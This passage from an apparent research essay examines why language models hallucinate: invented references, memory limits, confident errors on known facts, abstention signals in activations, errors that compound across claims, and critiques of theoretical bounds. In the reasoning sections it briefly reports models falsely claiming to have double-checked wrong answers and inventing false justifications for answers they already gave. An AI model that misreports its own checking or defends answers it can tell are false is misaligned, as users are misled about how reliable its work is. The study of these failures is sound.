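Kalai and Vempala expect few references to appear only once in the training data, except perhaps those to papers published within a day or so before the data were collected. They therefore suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause of errors about references.

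The errors remain common in models that can't search the web. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked each model to supply a missing reference. The share of responses that named a non-existent paper ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of the requests, to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B. The share was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Fifty of the passages had contained a fabricated reference, so a suitable paper may not exist for some of them. The rates for ordinary requests may therefore be lower.

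Those fifty passages also help rule out the explanation that the models were copying false references from their training data. If they had been, they should often have reproduced the published fabrications, but their titles bore little resemblance to the fabricated ones, and almost none of their identifiers matched.

Errors in references to real papers suggest that models fail to remember some details they saw in training. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually right and the others were invented. The model had evidently seen these papers in training, and most full records name every author. But other documents shorten the list to "et al.", so the training data contain the later names less often than the first.

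The results by model size support the same conclusion. For every developer with models of different sizes in the test, the smallest model had the lowest share of references with working identifiers. The share rose from 0.9% for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to 12.9% for the version with 235 billion, and from 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Models from one developer probably learn from similar text, so missing facts alone would not produce such large differences. But Topaz and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models may also have had more or different training.

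In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appears in training data. GPT-4.1 produced 100 references on 20 topics in computer science. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references. Accuracy rose most steeply around 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200.

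If 90 citations correspond to roughly 90 appearances in the training data, these papers are far from singletons, and the missing-mass argument can't explain why the model still got their details wrong. The thresholds are uncertain, because they come from one model and 100 references, and because Niimi counted the citations in October 2025, more than a year after the model's training data ended. Niimi also found that GPT-4.1 hardly learned publication years, whereas Topaz and colleagues found that years were nearly always right in references with working identifiers.

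Facts missing from the training data probably explain some invented references to recent work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. All ten invented more references when asked for recent ones. Recent papers are more likely to be missing from the training data. But the recent papers that are present have had less time to gather citations, so limited memory would produce the same result.

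Post-training may affect how many references a model invents. According to *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), recent versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cite far more sources than their predecessors when they answer research-level mathematics questions. The number of false references per response rose in all four pairs of models compared, even where the share of references that were false did not rise. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that developers reward models for citing sources found with a search tool, and that the models keep citing when the tool is unavailable. This would explain why a model offers a reference at all, but not why it fails to recall a real one.

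Kalai and Vempala propose having models look references up, which helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. Systems with web search still invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

### An experiment to separate missing facts from limited memory

The evidence on references favours limited memory over missing facts as the explanation for errors. However, a model could make similar errors because it had too little training to learn a paper's details, or because it stored them but cannot recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts in Wikipedia.

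A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Uzunoglu and colleagues used a suitable design to check whether variety in the training data explained their results. They drew 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 chemical systems and varied only how often each system appeared. At a singleton rate of 0, every system appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 systems appeared once and the other 1,000 six times. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, but Uzunoglu and colleagues did not report hallucinations for this test.

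The same design would work with invented references. Researchers would create a large collection of papers, leave some out, and train models of several sizes on the rest. Keeping the number of different papers fixed would remove the ambiguity in Miao and Kearns' results, because the two explanations would then make different predictions.

| Change or measurement | If missing facts cause the errors | If limited memory causes them |
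|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same data | About the same error rate, if calibration doesn't change | Fewer errors |
| Many unrelated facts added to the training data | About the same error rate for references | More errors |
| Prompts that name a paper and ask for its authors | Errors about papers left out of the data | Errors about papers in the data too |

The prompts in the last row are the most direct test because they show whether the model had seen the answer. If the model errs on papers that were in the data, training it for longer would show whether it had been trained too little. Giving it the text that precedes the authors' names in a training document would show whether it had stored the names but couldn't recall them. The researchers would also have to measure calibration at each step, since extra passes over the data can change it.

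Researchers could run a similar test on real models whose training data are public. They could count how often each paper's title and list of authors appear, then compare models of different sizes trained on the same text. Kalai and Vempala's suggestion about capacity would gain support if the larger models made fewer errors about papers that appear many times. If errors occurred mostly for papers that appear once or not at all, references would be less common in training data than Kalai and Vempala assumed, and their original theorem could explain more of the invented references.

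## What the theories leave out

Missing facts and limited memory both leave a model without an answer. But a model can also answer a question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer when the same question follows a different introduction.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied this in seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions several times and kept the ones it consistently answered correctly. Then they asked those questions again with a short introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a hard test that they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The models still answered most of the questions correctly, but got some wrong.

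Simhi and colleagues measured the models' certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side. Post-trained models were more confident in their mistakes. After the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B's wrong answers had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's wrong answers had a probability above 0.9.

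Models repeated these errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the questions that a model got confidently wrong after at least one introduction, 18–36% were confidently wrong after both, by the first-token measure. Random sets of its wrong answers would have overlapped by only 3–13%. Methods that abstain when a model is uncertain missed many of these errors, and a method that compares several sampled answers missed the most. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment works similarly, so it would probably let through a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

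None of the main explanations fits these errors well. The model can recall the fact, and credit for abstaining doesn't prevent confident errors. The classification theorem does formally cover these errors, because it treats the introduction as part of the prompt. Its defenders could add that unfamiliar prompts are likely to cause more errors, and that a base model predicting Bob's answers should sometimes predict a wrong one, since the text calls Alice smarter. But a child's request for help gives no reason to expect a wrong answer.

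A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates and separately tested whether they knew the two facts that decide the choice. One DeepSeek configuration answered both fact questions correctly for only 62% of the choices it got right. Some of the trivia answers may likewise have depended on shortcuts that a new introduction disrupted.

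### Signals of missing knowledge

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the activations for 64 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned something real, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the other something fictional, such as who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. They calculated

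r = average activations for fictional things − average activations for real things

and then changed the activations x of the model Qwen3-4B while it answered new questions:

x_new = x + m × r/‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, and m sets the size and sign of the change. In some of the middle layers, a positive m made the model abstain more often, even on questions about real things. A negative m made it answer more questions about fictional things. Changes along random directions had neither effect.

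*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar directions that indicate whether a model recognises a particular athlete or film. The directions came from a base model, but changing them in the chat version also affected whether it declined to answer. This suggests that pretraining produces the signal and post-training connects it to abstention.

A model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the person. When the commentator in *Paper close reading* asked Claude Opus 4.6 for Adam Kalai's birthday, the model declined to give a date but described him as a researcher at Microsoft, which he had left in 2023. A signal based on familiarity may be least reliable for people about whom a model has learned a little.

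### Why a correct signal may not control the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether ten post-trained models leaned towards answering or abstaining just before they wrote their first token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The *commit-abstain margin* is

Δ = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

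The sign of the margin Δ matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. Some of the test questions were unanswerable, for example because the accompanying passage lacked the necessary information. On average, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models contained some information about which questions were answerable. But the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

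The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's parts. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small set of parts, typically about 5%, largely determines its sign. Parts that push the margin towards answering tend to come earlier in the network than parts that push it towards abstaining. When a model rightly declined a question, the running total still moved towards answering through the first 80% of the network, then fell sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little for the model to abstain.

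Moderately strengthening the parts that favour abstaining reduced the rate at which the models answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate at which they declined answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain comes late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier lean towards answering.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the unmodified models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones. They also seem to lose information when they add the contributions together. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the contributions individually, using questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. It classified 81.4% of questions correctly, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable ones. *From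 Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports the same gap in models that answer questions about images. Their activations clearly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but the models didn't use this distinction when they wrote their answers.

Both studies concern questions that lack an answer, so they don't explain confident mistakes about known facts. And in some settings the internal signal does guide the output. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes the choice to abstain on multiple-choice questions with the formula

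probability of abstaining = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

where C is the model's internal confidence, T is a threshold and τ determines how sharply behaviour changes near it. With T = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, a model with a confidence of 0.4 abstains 88% of the time, and one with a confidence of 0.8 abstains 12% of the time. When the researchers manipulated either the confidence or the threshold, abstention changed as well.

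A model of this kind can make false statements because its confidence is wrong or because its threshold is too low. The argument about grading explains only a low threshold. Right-or-wrong scoring makes a threshold of zero optimal, so it gives developers little reason to make the output depend on an accurate confidence signal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that activations carry information about accuracy and uncertainty, and their account allows a model to detect that it is guessing and still guess. But a reward for guessing doesn't explain why a model would also decline to answer a third of the questions it could answer.

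### Slips in reasoning

The prompt contained everything the chatbot needed to find its mistake when it dropped a minus sign while solving x² + 2x − 1 = 0. Setting x to 1 + √2 makes the left side 4 + 4√2, or about 9.7, whereas −1 + √2 makes it 0. *Paper close reading* attributes the dropped sign to an error in logical reasoning rather than uncertainty. The rule for moving a number across an equals sign takes very little memory, and abstaining would be a poor fix for a model that had already done the harder steps.

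Models can also sound confident when they make such slips. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tested models on short puzzles about Alice's brothers and sisters. Claude 3 Opus sometimes wrote that it had double-checked a wrong solution and found no mistakes, and Command R+ called one of its wrong answers "straightforward and clear". Many models also made up persuasive explanations for their wrong answers. These models are long out of date, but the results show that a confident tone and a claim to have checked the work are poor evidence that an answer is right.

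The theories can partly accommodate such slips. A grader with an answer key gives no credit for a wrong root, so training on those grades should make slips rarer. But none of the theories predicts which step will go wrong. For arbitrary facts, one can calculate a minimum error rate by counting singletons, but nobody has a comparable count for dropped minus signs.

### Answers with many claims

A user who asks for a biography gets many claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

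| Number of claims | All true, if each is 95% reliable | All true, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true but aren't independent, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50%, when no two are ever false together, to 95%, when they are always false together.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem counts a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they concede in the preprint that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. Under this method, two models can have the same error rate even if one makes far more false claims. Suppose each biography contains ten claims. A model that gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently, makes at least one mistake in 40% of its biographies and averages half a false claim per biography.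 A model that writes 60% of its biographies perfectly and makes up everything in the rest also has a 40% error rate, but it averages four false claims per biography.

Counting whole texts can also make the theorem's bound useless. For example, a biography might contain ten claims, each with 365 possible values. If a random 5% of the claims are missing from the training data and the model guesses those uniformly, about 40% of its biographies will contain a falsehood. But a randomly chosen wrong biography in the Is-It-Valid test nearly always has nine or ten false claims, so the model easily rejects it. The model accepts biographies that are wrong only about the missing claims, but these almost never appear in the test. The misclassification rate is therefore close to zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will produce any falsehoods.

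The theorem works much better when applied to each claim separately. The misclassification rate is 2.5%, and the minimum error rate is 0.05 − 1/364, or about 4.7% per claim. Working out the error rate for whole biographies from this requires knowing how the errors combine, which the theorem doesn't address.

The choice between answering and abstaining is also too simple for long answers. Suppose an answer makes ten independent claims, nine of them 99% likely to be true and the tenth only 60%. All ten will be true 55% of the time. If the model leaves out the doubtful claim, the other nine will all be true 91% of the time. Kalai and colleagues mention omitting details, hedging and asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty, but their mathematics covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

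### Early mistakes that later text defends

In real text, one false claim can lead to another. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents three sets of questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation with at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models therefore often made claims they could identify as false, in support of an answer they had already given.

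A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. People's explanations usually support the answers that come before them, so once a wrong answer is in the text, a false justification becomes a likely continuation. A model that reasons before it answers may avoid this.

Kalai and colleagues list snowballing among the causes that other researchers have proposed. Their theorem compares the probabilities of complete texts, so it counts a wrong answer with a false defence as one error, the same as a wrong answer alone. The theorem still holds when mistakes snowball, but it doesn't show how an early mistake increases the number of false claims a user reads.

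### What counts as false

Kalai and Vempala count a statement as true if the source could produce it. Das and Srivastava point out that this framework therefore has no semantic notion of truth. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates exactly when it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

This rarely matters for arbitrary facts, because nearly all the unseen statements a model could make about them are false anyway, but it matters more for other kinds of statement. The preprint's description of models that guess when uncertain suggests a third meaning. The table compares the definitions.

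| Statement | Plausible falsehood? | Outside the source? | Wrong guess made when uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up birthday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sign error in the equation | Yes | Yes | No |
| A misconception that the source repeats | Yes | No | No |
| A true statement that the source never makes | No | Yes | No |

Hallucination rates from studies that use different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

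Under another common definition, a hallucination is any output that the training data don't support. Kalai and colleagues argue that their bound applies to this definition too, because error-free training data can't support a false statement. But their theorem leaves the set of errors abstract, so it gives a misspelled greeting the same weight as an invented court case.

### Hallucination as bad estimation

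Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, locate the problem in the loss that training minimises. They consider an estimator that gives a single output a, and whose loss is its average squared distance from the correct answer A:

loss = E‖a − A‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2a − 2E[A] = 0, so the best output is the average of the possible answers. That average may not be a possible answer. For example, suppose half of the records list someone's birthday as 2 January and half as 30 December. The average day of the year is 2 July, which is in none of the records.

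They call an output a *δ-hallucination* if its probability is at most δ under every hidden circumstance that could have produced the answer, such as which record is correct. They prove that for infinitely many distributions, even the estimator with the lowest possible loss hallucinates in this sense, so more data or a larger model wouldn't help.

The argument applies poorly to language models, which don't average answers. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals the source's, and a model that samples from that distribution will write 2 January or 30 December, never 2 July. Liu and colleagues say that their results also hold for cross-entropy because its optimum is the true distribution, but sampling from the true distribution doesn't produce averages. Averaging is a more natural explanation for images, where a blend of a cat and a dog is a possible output. Their definition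 can also classify good answers as hallucinations. If a question has 10,000 equally good answers, each has a probability of 0.0001, so with δ = 0.001 every one of them is a hallucination.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the probability of hallucination, but describes it as relatively loose. The bound is a product of factors, one for each hidden circumstance. If the average answers under each circumstance are normally distributed, each factor is at most 1/3, so with ten circumstances the bound is below 0.002%.

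Their experiment with text is also weak evidence. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, then compared the models' answers with common wrong answers in TruthfulQA. With more training, the similarity score rose from 0.20 to about 0.25 for one model and from 0.19 to about 0.21 for the other. But the score measures matching strings of characters, so a true answer worded like a false one also scores highly.

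They are right that training rewards a model for matching a distribution while a user wants one correct answer, but Kalai and Vempala make this more general point without the averaging.

### What a lower bound leaves unexplained

Das and Srivastava anticipate the objection that their theory covers only some errors. They note that language models also hallucinate in other ways, which would only raise the total. Kalai and colleagues argue similarly that a high rate of invented references doesn't contradict a lower bound.

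This reply is logically correct, but other errors can weaken a bound while raising the error rate. In the birthday example, copied falsehoods did this by widening the calibration gap. In post-trained models, the gap may be so large that the bound falls to zero. The theorem would then be compatible with any error rate, so it would explain none of the errors that users of those models see.

A lower bound on a model's error rate doesn't explain the errors above it. If missing facts imply that a model must make false statements at least 5% of the time, and it actually does so 12% of the time, the theorem is correct but doesn't account for the other 7 percentage points. They could come from confident mistakes about known facts, dropped signs or false defences of earlier errors. Training data that supplied every missing fact could eliminate the first 5 points and leave the other 7 unchanged. To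 tell the remaining causes apart, researchers have to study how particular networks compute their answers, which the theorems leave out so that they can apply to every network.
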